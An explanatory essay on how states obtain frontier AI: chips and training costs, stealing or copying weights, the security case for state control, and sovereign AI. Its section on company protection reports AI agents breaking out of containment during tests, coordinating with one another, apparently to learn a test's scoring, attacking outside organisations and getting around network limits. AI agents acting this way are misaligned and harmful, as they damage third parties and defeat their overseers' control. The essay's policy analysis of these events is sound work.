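# How states compete for frontier AI: building it, nationalising it, stealing it and controlling who gets it

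## What a state needs to have frontier AI

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability anyone has reached. A few companies make such models, and governments want them for intelligence work, cyber operations, science and economic growth. A government can get one in several ways. It can build one at home, or take authority over a company that already makes them, in the extreme case by nationalising it (taking ownership of the company or its assets). It can steal a model, or copy one by downloading a model its maker has published or by training a new model on an existing model's answers (distillation). A foreign company or state can also supply one.

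A country can "have" frontier AI in different senses, though people often talk as if it were a single condition. A ministry with a paid account at a foreign company and a government with its own laboratory both have it, but they can do very different things with it, partly because of what a model physically is.

### From chips to weights

A language model is a long calculation that uses billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. The weights start out random, so the model's output is gibberish. During training, chips run text through the calculation, compare the model's prediction of the next token (a word or piece of a word) with the actual one, and shift every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After trillions of tokens, the predictions are good. Developers then train the model further on tasks such as coding and mathematics, reinforcing whatever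 worked. The result is a file of weights, and anyone who has that file and enough chips can run the model.

Frontier AI requires chips, electricity, data, algorithmic insights (the methods and know-how that make training or running a model more effective) and skilled people. Few companies supply the chips. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, pointed out that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the dual-use goods on the nuclear suppliers' control list has at least six manufacturers. The more chips a state uses, the more electricity it needs. Belfield projected that the largest training run possible by 2030 would need tens of millions of top-end chips and 5 gigawatts, about what the largest nuclear plants produce. That projection dates from September 2024, so it is only a rough guide to scale.

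Data is easier to get, at least for the first stage of training. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, argues that developers train mostly on public internet text, which any team can collect, and that the data worth guarding comes later, from fine-tuning and serving particular customers.

Chips alone evidently don't determine how capable a model is. Methods and people matter too, and a good deal of what they add is know-how that researchers carry in their heads and that a copy of the model doesn't include. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates the compute, or processing power, used to train models. It estimates 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (FLOP) for GPT-5, a 2025 model from the American company OpenAI, and 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, which the American company xAI released a month earlier. xAI therefore seems to have used more than seven times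 as much compute for a model that is no better than GPT-5 and perhaps slightly worse. Grok 4 scored 147 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from more than 50 tests on a scale that sets GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI labels both compute estimates speculative, and the margins of error on the scores overlap.

### Training a model and running it

Running a trained model is called inference. Grogan describes training as a large, infrequent capital cost, and inference as a running cost that continues for the model's whole life. Like training, inference needs a lot of chips, as simple arithmetic shows.

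By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for every token of training text, and running takes about two operations per weight for every token the model reads or writes. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them on any one token. Grogan gives its training text as roughly 22 tokens per weight, or about 14.8 trillion tokens. Multiply it out:

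6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

which agrees with Epoch AI's estimate for the model. Running costs 2 × 37 billion = 74 billion operations per token. So once users have put about 44 trillion tokens through the model, three times the training text, running it has taken as much compute as making it did.

Ten million people at 10,000 tokens a day would take about fifteen months to get there. If each of them instead had software agents working through a million tokens a day, it would take less than five days. (This treats all operations as equally cheap. In practice chips tend to sit idle more when they run a model than when they train one, so the real need is greater.)

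A state short of chips has trouble with both training and inference. A frontier training run occupies a large fraction of a company's computing power for months, as Belfield notes, and the chips have to work together. Inference can be spread over many sites, but demand for it is continuous.

### Five grades of access

The weakest grade of access is use through a foreign provider. Officials send requests over a network to a company's data centre and get answers back. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, had this kind of access when it tested the American company Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 before its release, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports. The provider decides who can use which model. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2, a version of the same underlying model for cybersecurity and biomedical work, only to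 organisations that apply for it, and OpenAI keeps GPT-6 Cyber for approved security customers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

Assured supply is the same use, backed by a commitment that would hold even in a dispute with the provider or its government. Clear examples are hard to find. OpenAI's partnership with NATO, which Zvi's *AI #195* lists among the news of November 2026, may be a step in that direction, depending on what the terms allow if OpenAI wants to withdraw. Belfield's stronger option, still only a proposal, is a joint project in which the United States and its allies would carry out frontier training runs together, with access to chips as the incentive to join.

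If a state has a model's weights, nobody abroad can switch the model off. In June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model, which anyone may download, and any government with suitable chips can now run it on its own premises. GLM-5.2 is somewhat behind the best models. It scored 153 on the ECI when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro stood at 161.

A state also needs the ability to make the next model. Moonshot, another Chinese company, released Kimi K2 in July 2025 with a score of 140 and reached 151 with Kimi K2.6 by April 2026. That gain of 11 points in nine months almost exactly matches the pace of the frontier, which Epoch AI estimates at 14 points a year since September 2024. A country with a company like Moonshot gets a series of new models, not just the one it would have from a single model file.

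Finally, a state may have authority over a company that makes frontier models. According to Grogan, the US government formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February 2026 and excluded it from government contracts. Anthropic challenged this in court on 9 March. The government showed that it could penalise a frontier developer, but this is less power than it would need to direct the developer's research. By imposing the penalty, it also gave up buying the developer's models.

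These grades rank independence, and they don't form a strict ladder. A government can have legal authority over a company and hold no weights at all. A country can contain a first-rate laboratory whose work its own government can't command. The routes therefore end in different places:

| Route | What the state gets | What it may still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Building at home | The weights and the ability to make the next model | Authority over the builder, if a private company does the work |
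| Nationalising | Authority over the maker, and with it the weights | The next model, if the researchers leave or chips stop arriving |
| Stealing | One copy of the weights; stolen research methods also help towards making the next model | Chips, and any later version |
| Copying | By download, an open-weight model. By distillation, a model with some of the original's abilities | The newest capabilities; distillation also takes chips and trained staff |
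| Supply from abroad | Use, or assured supply if the promise is firm; the weights, if the supplier hands them over | Independence from the supplier |

Nationalising is open only to a state with such a company within its legal reach, which at present rules out nearly everyone.

### Who leads, and for how long

As of late November 2026, the leading companies are American. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, Google released three Gemini 4 models between 10 and 18 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Which company is ahead depends on the test. Fable 5.2 and Astra are tied for first on the ECI. On another composite, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Astra 62. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026)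 ranks Astra first on a benchmark of economically valuable work. China has the strongest challengers, including Alibaba, which launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

No model leads for long. GPT-4 led the ECI for 352 days from March 2023. Between February 2024, when it lost the lead, and June 2026, Epoch AI counted 17 leading models, which led for a median of about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 led the longest in that period, at 98 days.

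A reader would be right to be careful with the seven-week figure, because Epoch AI counts any rise in the estimated score as a change of leader, and some of these changes fall within the margin of error. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* describes September's ranking, in which the top three models scored 166, 164 and 162. A user whose model falls to second place by two points loses very little.

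The count also treats each model separately, though a state might care more about which company leads. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days before OpenAI's own o1 overtook it, so the company's lead over that stretch lasted 194 days. GPT-5 Pro similarly replaced GPT-5 after 61 days. Such changes reduce the value of having a copy of one model, but not the value of having authority over a developer or being able to develop models oneself.

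### A copy of the best weights, few chips and no research team

Suppose a state steals the weights of today's best AI model. It has engineers who can install the model and a few hundred suitable chips, but no researchers who could improve it. Does the state have frontier AI?

Grogan would largely agree that a state with a frontier model's weights has frontier AI. He argues that a government with the weights "commands the capability on its own terms", free of the vendor's policies and finances. He is right about independence from the vendor, which can't withdraw a file stored on the government's own disks. He says less about chips and time.

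A state needs enough chips to run the model. The sizes of the leading closed models are not public, so this estimate uses DeepSeek-V3 as a stand-in. At one byte per weight, it takes up 671 gigabytes, the memory of about nine Nvidia H100 chips at 80 gigabytes each. A few hundred chips would hold a few dozen copies, and each copy can handle many requests at once. With a larger model, the number of copies would fall in proportion. A few dozen copies are plenty for a cyber unit or a room of intelligence analysts, but not enough for a whole civil service, let alone an economy.

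The copy also ages. If the median holds, it stops being the best model in the world after about seven weeks, though as noted above this may mean little at first. The frontier's rate of progress matters more. With the frontier rising 14 points a year, the copy is 7 points behind after six months and 14 after twelve. When Epoch AI launched the index, it observed that 5 points roughly matched a doubling of the length of task a model can complete, measured by the time a skilled human would need. If that relation still holds, which is uncertain, then after a year the newest models can handle tasks about seven times as long as the copy can.

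Stealing a model looks less worthwhile when the stolen model is compared with those anyone can download for free, because its lead over them would last only months. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points. If this continues, anyone will be able to download a model as good as the stolen one about four months after the theft. The lead may last longer, since closing an 8-point gap at 14 points a year would take nearly seven months. Epoch AI also notes some evidence that open-weight developers tune their models more heavily to the tests, which would make the gap look smaller than it is.

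An old copy of a model keeps its abilities, so it remains as useful as ever for jobs whose difficulty stays fixed, such as translation, sorting intercepted messages and routine programming. It becomes less useful in contests, where the opponent improves, such as the search for software flaws. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June 2026, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds such flaws by itself. If AI caused that jump, as seems likely, an attacker with an older model is searching software that defenders have already checked with the same model. The attacker will still find victims among those who are slow to install repairs. The state can also use the copy to find and fix flaws in its own software.

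A state without trained researchers can do little more with its copy of a model than connect it to current documents, so that its answers can draw on information from after its training ended. Researchers could also adapt the model to new tasks or use it to produce training material for a successor.

A state that stole a company's model file would have a model that nobody could take away. But by the following spring, the company's ordinary paying customers would have a better model running on far more chips, for as long as the company and its government allowed it. The stolen file may well be worth more than a subscription for a few secret uses in a crisis, but the subscription would be worth more for almost everything else.

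## The national security case for control, premise by premise

The case for state control of frontier AI usually rests on national security. Written out in full, it needs five premises:

1. Frontier AI gives its holder a large military, intelligence or cyber advantage.
2. A lead of a few months matters.
3. It is dangerous for rival states or criminals to have the same models.
4. Companies left alone won't protect the technology well enough.
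5. State control would do better.

A state can control the inputs to AI, above all chips and research know-how. It can control models by deciding who may use or download them, as the US government did in its June 2026 order on Anthropic's models. Or it can control developers, with anything from inspections to outright ownership. Someone who accepts only some of the premises might well support chip controls but see no reason for nationalisation.

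"National security" is just as broad. *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre and Predd, 2025), a paper for the American research organisation RAND, lists five dangers from AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking. One state might suddenly gain a decisive "wonder weapon". The balance of power might shift more gradually, as AI changes economies and armed forces. People without expertise might become able to make weapons of mass destruction. AI systems might act on their own in ways that threaten everyone. And rivalry over AI might make the world less stable. Reducing one danger can make another worse. For example, a government that hurries to get the wonder weapon first has less time to check that it can control what it builds.

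### What a frontier model adds

The best public evidence concerns cyber operations. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and has models try to take them over. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes ten attempts by Anthropic's model in April 2026, each with up to 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three attempts and averaging 22 steps across all ten. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

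OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then finished the range in two of ten attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives later figures of three in ten for GPT-5.5 and six in ten for a newer version of Mythos Preview. The newer Mythos also completed "Cooling Tower", a range with industrial control systems, in three of ten attempts. No earlier model had completed it.

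Ten runs are a small sample for ranking models. If GPT-5.5 and the newer Mythos were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least as wide as six to three about a quarter of the time. The safer conclusion is that both models can sometimes do something no model could do before April.

The simulated networks were also easy targets. AISI gave the models a foothold inside, there were no defenders, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. A harder test followed in December, on a network that AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes as having stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Luck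 is not a serious explanation, because a model with an even chance on each run would succeed twelve times in a row only about once in 4,000 tries.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the test's weaknesses. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and some Windows protections, no human team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models more access than AISI intended. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency, warned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he thought it possible, perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks by themselves.

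AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That seems right about the models' skill, since they could do better with a bigger budget or a human guide. It is less clear that this applies to attacks on real organisations, where defenders might notice and respond.

OpenAI had already given GPT-6 Astra its highest rating for cyber risk, "Critical", on 1 September. The rating comes from the company's Preparedness Framework. In the 2025 version, a model is Critical if, without human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from only a general goal. A Critical model needs safeguards while it is still in development, whereas a model rated "High", one level down, needs them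 before release. The rating has no legal force. OpenAI set the threshold, made the assessment and chose the response, which included reserving the full cyber abilities for a small group of testers.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, gives a somewhat milder verdict on the same model. It describes a meaningful risk to real systems but no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The model's success rate at evading detection was 52%, hardly better than GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. This may partly reconcile Irregular's result with AISI's, because an attacker that is good at breaking in but mediocre at hiding would do very well on a network where nobody monitors the alarms.

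How much a state gains from this depends on what it could already do. The United States and China already employ people who can break into well-defended networks, so a model mainly lets them run more operations at once. A smaller state might gain a skill it never had. Outside cyber operations, there is much less public evidence of a military or intelligence advantage, partly because the agencies that would know don't publish their results.

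So far, a government has good reason to make sure it can use the best models. That calls for a mild form of control, such as a contract that guarantees supply. The government doesn't yet have a reason to deny the models to anyone else or to run the company.

### Whether a few months matter

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted a single state-led project and made the best-known argument that an early lead in AI would be decisive. He expects millions of copies of AI systems to take over AI research and make a decade of progress in methods in a year or less. A state a few months ahead could then have systems far more capable than people while its rival's were only about as capable as people. It could use them to design weapons its rival could not defend against.

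If ten years of progress fit into one, a four-month lead equals 40 months of progress at the old pace. But a rival on the same path reaches the same point four months later, and its own progress then speeds up too, so the lead in time is still four months. That lead becomes permanent only if the leader uses those months to do something the rival can't undo, such as disabling the rival's weapons or data centres.

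The argument therefore depends on more than fast software progress. The leader must turn better software into working weapons or operations within the window, which may involve factories, tests and soldiers who know how to use the results. It must also be willing to use these capabilities, and the rival must not steal or copy the model in the meantime. The risk of theft is one of Aschenbrenner's main reasons for wanting tight security at the companies.

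The political scientist Jeffrey Ding doubts that being first decides much. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that countries gain lasting power from a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, by spreading it through the whole economy. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemistry, but the United States did better at spreading machine tools and mass-production methods, helped by colleges that trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers, and it became the leading economy. In the 1980s Japan led in consumer electronics and some kinds of chips, and many people expected it to overtake the United States. But American firms used computers across more of the economy, and Japan never caught up.

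On this view, a government that wants to win should worry less about when a breakthrough happens and more about how many people can use it.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), two computer scientists, make a related case in *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish improving models from turning them into useful products, and both from the slow changes organisations must make to benefit from those products. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors because owners first had to rearrange the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades too. They also oppose making attempts to stop the spread of models a main security policy. They argue that such attempts concentrate power in a few organisations and leave everyone exposed when they fail, so they would rather governments strengthened defences.

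A spy agency, however, can use a model for cyber operations without waiting for hospitals and law firms to reorganise themselves. Ding's cases are about economic strength over decades, so they can't rule out a short period in which one state could do serious harm. AI may also spread faster than electric motors did, since it travels over existing networks and can automate some of its own installation. Three industrial revolutions are also a small sample.

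However, armed forces do have to reorganise. Mitre and Predd take the possibility of a wonder weapon seriously, but they also point out that new technology has rarely produced one. An institution's ability to adopt a technology has usually mattered more than being the first to discover it.

Leads in cyber operations were short in 2026, at least between American companies. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 was nearly as good as Mythos Preview within a month of Mythos Preview's announcement, and that the head start promised to defenders was vanishing faster than expected. The American lead over China is wider. AISI reports that the Chinese model Kimi K3 trailed the leading American closed models on cyber tasks when AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested it in July.

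The faster AI progresses, the larger the gap in capability that a short lead in time creates. AISI measures the length of a cyber task by the time a human expert would need to complete it. In February it estimated that the length of task models could complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, the models of a rival seven months behind can complete tasks only about a third as long. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above the trend. The estimate is less certain for the longest tasks, because only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and the newest models solved nearly all of them.

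A few months of exclusive use clearly help defenders who want to repair their systems before attackers get similar tools. This benefit is narrower than lasting dominance, but it doesn't depend on any theory of runaway progress. Ding seems to have the better argument about economic strength. A decisive military lead depends on whether AI research speeds up as much as Aschenbrenner expects, and on how quickly the results can be put to use in the physical world.

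If leads matter, inputs are the natural thing to control. A rival with fewer chips will train its models later. It will also run fewer copies of them, which would slow the spread of AI through its economy. Chip controls could therefore make sense even to someone who agrees with Ding that diffusion decides the contest, though whether they work is a separate question. Even a very valuable lead does not require the state to own the company that holds it.

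### Rivals and criminals with the same models

A frontier model gives some extra capacity to a rival state that already has good hackers, but it may help a small criminal group much more, partly because of the price. According to Help Net Security, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's hardened network took 15.4 hours and cost $168. A professional tester would probably charge more than that for a day. The group would still have to get past the safeguards that AISI had switched off, or wait for an open-weight model without effective safeguards.

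Criminals have already begun to use weaker tools. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* describes an attack that disrupted online services at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions in November 2026. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI tools appeared to have enabled it. The government is still investigating and hasn't named the attackers or the tools.

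The NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the NCSC found that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that their tools gave them no ability that ordinary attackers lacked. These findings weaken the case for restricting frontier models, because they suggest that older models and ordinary tools are enough. Fixing the weaknesses quickly would have stopped many of these attacks, whoever had access to the newest model.

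Restrictions on a closed model also work only until open models catch up. AISI found in mid-2026 that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. By AISI's measurements, the lag in 2025 was six to ten months. If the newer lag holds, an open-weight model that matches GPT-6 Astra on cyber tasks will be released between January and April 2027, and anyone will be able to download it. AISI cautions that its finding doesn't predict whether open-weight developers will reproduce the large jumps in cyber ability seen in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Haigh nevertheless expects open models to reach comparable cyber abilities during 2027.

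Biology is the other standard worry, and the best experiment so far is rather reassuring. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. One group could use AI models and the internet, the other only the internet. Both attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the other group, a difference of one person.

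AI may still have helped in the trial. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, though no difference was statistically significant. In the pooled data, the best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So the trial can't rule out a substantial benefit or a small handicap. It tested models from mid-2025, and the models of late 2026 are much stronger.

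The trial differs from the cyber tests because a model can carry out a network attack from start to finish on computers, whereas a person has to do laboratory work by hand. Good written advice doesn't give that person practical skill. A state with trained biologists already has people with that skill, so the trial provides very little evidence about rival states.

This part of the case supports control over models. A government can require companies to check who their most sensitive users are and to guard the weights. It could also restrict open release, but this would have little effect on models that foreign companies publish. If a restriction is meant to keep a cyber tool from criminals for six months, its value depends largely on how many systems their owners repair in that time.

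### Whether companies protect it well enough

A company that makes frontier models has to keep thieves out. It also has to keep its own AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks by themselves) from doing damage outside the company, which several agents did in 2026.

The largest case began on 11 July. OpenAI was testing the cyber skills of its agents when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, also investigated. It reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them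 had joined the attack. The main aim seems to have been to find out how the test's scoring worked.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three real organisations during faulty tests, the earliest in April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). It disclosed a fourth incident in September. On 20 September an OpenAI agent got around limits on its network access during training and asked an outside chatbot questions. The Associated Press reported that other OpenAI agents had probed American government websites over the summer.

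These cases are quite damaging evidence about companies' ability to contain their AI, but none is a theft, so they are little evidence of whether a foreign spy could take a company's weights. In the Hugging Face case, the victim noticed the attack before the company whose agents were responsible did. The incidents also happened at two companies that talk a great deal about safety, so it is hard to blame one careless firm.

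After the September incident, OpenAI stopped the affected training run and paused other work in which its most capable models use tools. It later shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. This is arguably how a responsible developer behaves, but the pauses were voluntary and came after outsiders had suffered some of the harm. Companies have a reason to underspend on containment, because they pay for it while rivals and strangers share the benefit.

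The incidents support the conclusion that outsiders shouldn't have to rely on a company's own judgement of how much protection is enough. They don't show that the companies can't improve. This is a reason to control developers through security standards, inspections and a duty to report incidents.

### Whether the state would do better

To justify state ownership, its supporters would have to show that it would cause less expected harm than private ownership with strict regulation. Evidence that unregulated companies cause too much harm doesn't settle that comparison, because it covers neither state ownership nor strictly regulated companies.

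The same security premises can also lead to deregulation, the opposite of control. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) describes how companies and politicians use the fear of a rival to argue against oversight. They say that if every month counts in the race with China, any rule that causes a month's delay endangers the nation. Abiri calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice". His examples include a ten-year ban on state-level AI regulation that the US Congress considered in 2025. Supporters of the ban warned that the United States would lose the race without it.

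Abiri replies that leads don't last, that good rules needn't slow innovation much, and that removing safeguards makes a country less secure. As evidence that leads don't last, he cites a gap between American and Chinese systems that shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months, but that figure measures performance on tests, an imperfect guide to military or cyber power. Much of the research he cites on regulation and innovation comes from environmental policy, and AI may differ. These doubts don't undermine his point about the rhetoric. Someone who says "national security" may want the state to take over a company or to leave it alone, and the listener can only tell which from the remaining premises.

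States can also exert control over AI companies without owning them. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a system modelled on those for nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous organisms. Before releasing a frontier system, a company would have to write a "national security case", a structured argument that the system poses no unacceptable threat. Any event that weakened a claim in the argument would count as an incident, which the company would have to report to a government agency within 24 hours. The agency could investigate, coordinate an emergency response and order all relevant companies to improve their security.

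Ortega's scheme, as drafted, would have missed the 2026 incidents, because it covers systems only after public release and the agents escaped during tests and training. He notes that companies could also write safety cases for internal use. A rule extended this way would directly address late detection and voluntary disclosure while leaving the companies in private hands.

Unlike a company, a government can vet staff against secret files, run counter-intelligence operations and arrest spies. But it can do much of this for a private company, and its own security record is mixed. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that the US National Security Agency had developed, and criminals and foreign states soon used them. One of the tools helped the WannaCry ransomware spread through British hospitals.

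Public bodies have also had trouble with AI agents. During a routine cyber test in 2026, agents run by AISI, a government institute with specialist staff, took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI disclosed the incident, tightened its test environment and later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted an unauthorised attack. The incident suggests that the difficulty lies partly in the agents themselves and that a change of owner wouldn't remove it. But this is one incident at a body that tests models and doesn't build them, so it can't show that a state-run developer would be worse than OpenAI or Anthropic.

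## Building a frontier model at home

A state with no frontier developer to regulate or take over can try to create one. People often judge whether a country could afford this by the price of a training run, which is easy to calculate.

### The price of one run

Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips spend a lot of time waiting for data, however, so assume they achieve 35% of that. A run of 100 days lasts 8.64 million seconds, which gives:

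5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 8.64 million) ≈ 165,000 chips

The 35% is realistic. DeepSeek reported that training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.79 million chip-hours on a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. The run required 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, so the chips achieved about 33%. A state with half as many chips could train for 200 days instead of 100, but the frontier would rise by about four points on the Epoch Capabilities Index in the extra 100 days.

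Epoch AI estimates that an H100 cost $26,000 in 2025, so 165,000 of them would cost $4.3 billion. Nvidia's newer GB200 does about 2.5 times as many operations a second, so the same run would need only 66,000, costing about $2.4 billion. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the full cost of a data centre, including chips, servers, cooling and the building, at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. The 66,000 chips and their servers would draw roughly 120 megawatts, so the data centre would cost a little over $5 billion.

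Renting is cheaper for a single run. The run takes 397 million H100-hours, which would cost between $0.8 billion and $1.1 billion at the March 2026 price of roughly $2.00 to $2.82 an hour reported by SemiAnalysis, a firm that tracks the chip market. Epoch AI's own estimate for Grok 4 is only $490 million, because it assumes 246 million chip-hours at about $2 each. That would require each chip to have averaged about 56% of 10¹⁵ operations a second, perhaps by using less precise but faster arithmetic. The estimates of compute and chip-hours both rest largely on vague public statements by xAI, so either could be far from the true figure.

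Electricity is a small part of the bill. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Epoch AI roughly doubles that for other equipment, adds a fifth for cooling and power losses, and assumes that average use is three-quarters of the peak. The 165,000 chips would then use about 507 gigawatt-hours in 100 days. That costs $42 million at 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, the average American industrial price in Epoch AI's data-centre model. Getting a grid connection that can supply 280 megawatts at peak may well be harder than paying for the power.

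### What the figure leaves out

The final training run for a released model follows many experiments, failed attempts and unreleased models. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that final runs made up 9.6% of spending on research computing at OpenAI in 2024, and 22.6% and 12.3% at two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. If the $490 million for Grok 4 was a similar share, xAI's research computing cost between $2.2 billion and $5.1 billion. This range is rough because a year's experiments serve several models.

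A latecomer might need fewer experiments, because it can see what worked for others. Final training runs should then take up a larger share of its budget. MiniMax's figures fit this idea but Z.ai's don't, and Denain and Wu rightly draw no firm conclusion from three companies.

Salaries are an additional cost. Epoch AI's *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, an older study of models such as GPT-4, found that research staff accounted for 29–49% of development costs.

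Serving users also takes compute. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company made an operating loss that quarter despite $17 billion in revenue. Anthropic mainly blamed compute it had bought on short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its multi-year deals. A government that suddenly needed thousands of chips would probably pay the same prices. Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on compute and infrastructure.

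The models of late 2026 probably cost more to train than Grok 4 did. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, while chip performance per dollar has risen about 49% a year since 2023. If both trends have continued, a frontier run costs about 3.4 times as much each year. A run in November 2026, sixteen months after Grok 4's release, would then cost around $2.5 billion. That may be too high, because developers can also improve their models without larger runs. A run the size of GPT-5's, by Epoch AI's speculative estimate, would need only about 22,000 H100s for 100 days.

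Grogan goes much further, arguing that frontier capability no longer requires massive spending on training. His main evidence is DeepSeek-R1, which he says cost under $6 million, a thousandth of what Anthropic's chief executive had projected for frontier models. But DeepSeek gave that figure as the rental price of the final training run for DeepSeek-V3, the model underneath R1, and said it excluded earlier research and experiments. That run also used about 150 times less compute than Grok 4's. DeepSeek did show that a skilled team can follow the frontier cheaply, but a government hoping to do the same would have to budget for the earlier research as well as the final run.

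### Three things called sovereign AI

Sovereign AI is AI capacity that a state can use without another state's permission. Governments use the phrase to describe training a model from scratch, adapting an open-weight model, and owning data centres that run foreign models. These approaches differ greatly in cost and in what they protect against.

A state that trains a model from scratch, starting from random weights, gets a model nobody can withdraw and a team that can make the next one. It also knows what went into the training, which matters if it fears that a foreign developer has hidden a flaw in a model. But it will usually still depend on foreign chips, and its model may be worse than the alternatives.

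South Korea is strict about what counts as building a model from scratch. In 2025 its science ministry chose five teams to compete for public support. In January 2026 it dropped the team led by Naver, the country's largest internet company, partly because Naver's model used weights from Alibaba's Qwen to process images.

Adapting an open-weight model costs far less than training one from scratch. In 2025 a university in Abu Dhabi made its K2 Think model by training a version of Alibaba's Qwen further on reasoning tasks. The original developer can't take such a model back, but if Alibaba stopped publishing new weights, the university would need another supplier or its own base model. It later helped to train a base model. An adapted model also inherits habits from its original training, including political ones, and further training may remove only some of them.

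A national data centre keeps sensitive documents in the country and provides capacity when chips are scarce elsewhere. But if it runs a closed foreign model, the developer can withhold updates or end the contract, and the developer's government can order it to do so. American law can also require American companies to hand over data they store abroad. The owner is in a much better position if it keeps an open-weight model ready to run on the same chips, although it may need a foreign licence to import more chips.

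### China's national effort

Chinese companies, rather than a single state laboratory, train their own models from scratch and publish many of them. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, Z.ai grew out of Tsinghua University, and Alibaba funds Qwen from its shopping and cloud businesses. These companies compete with each other for staff and customers.

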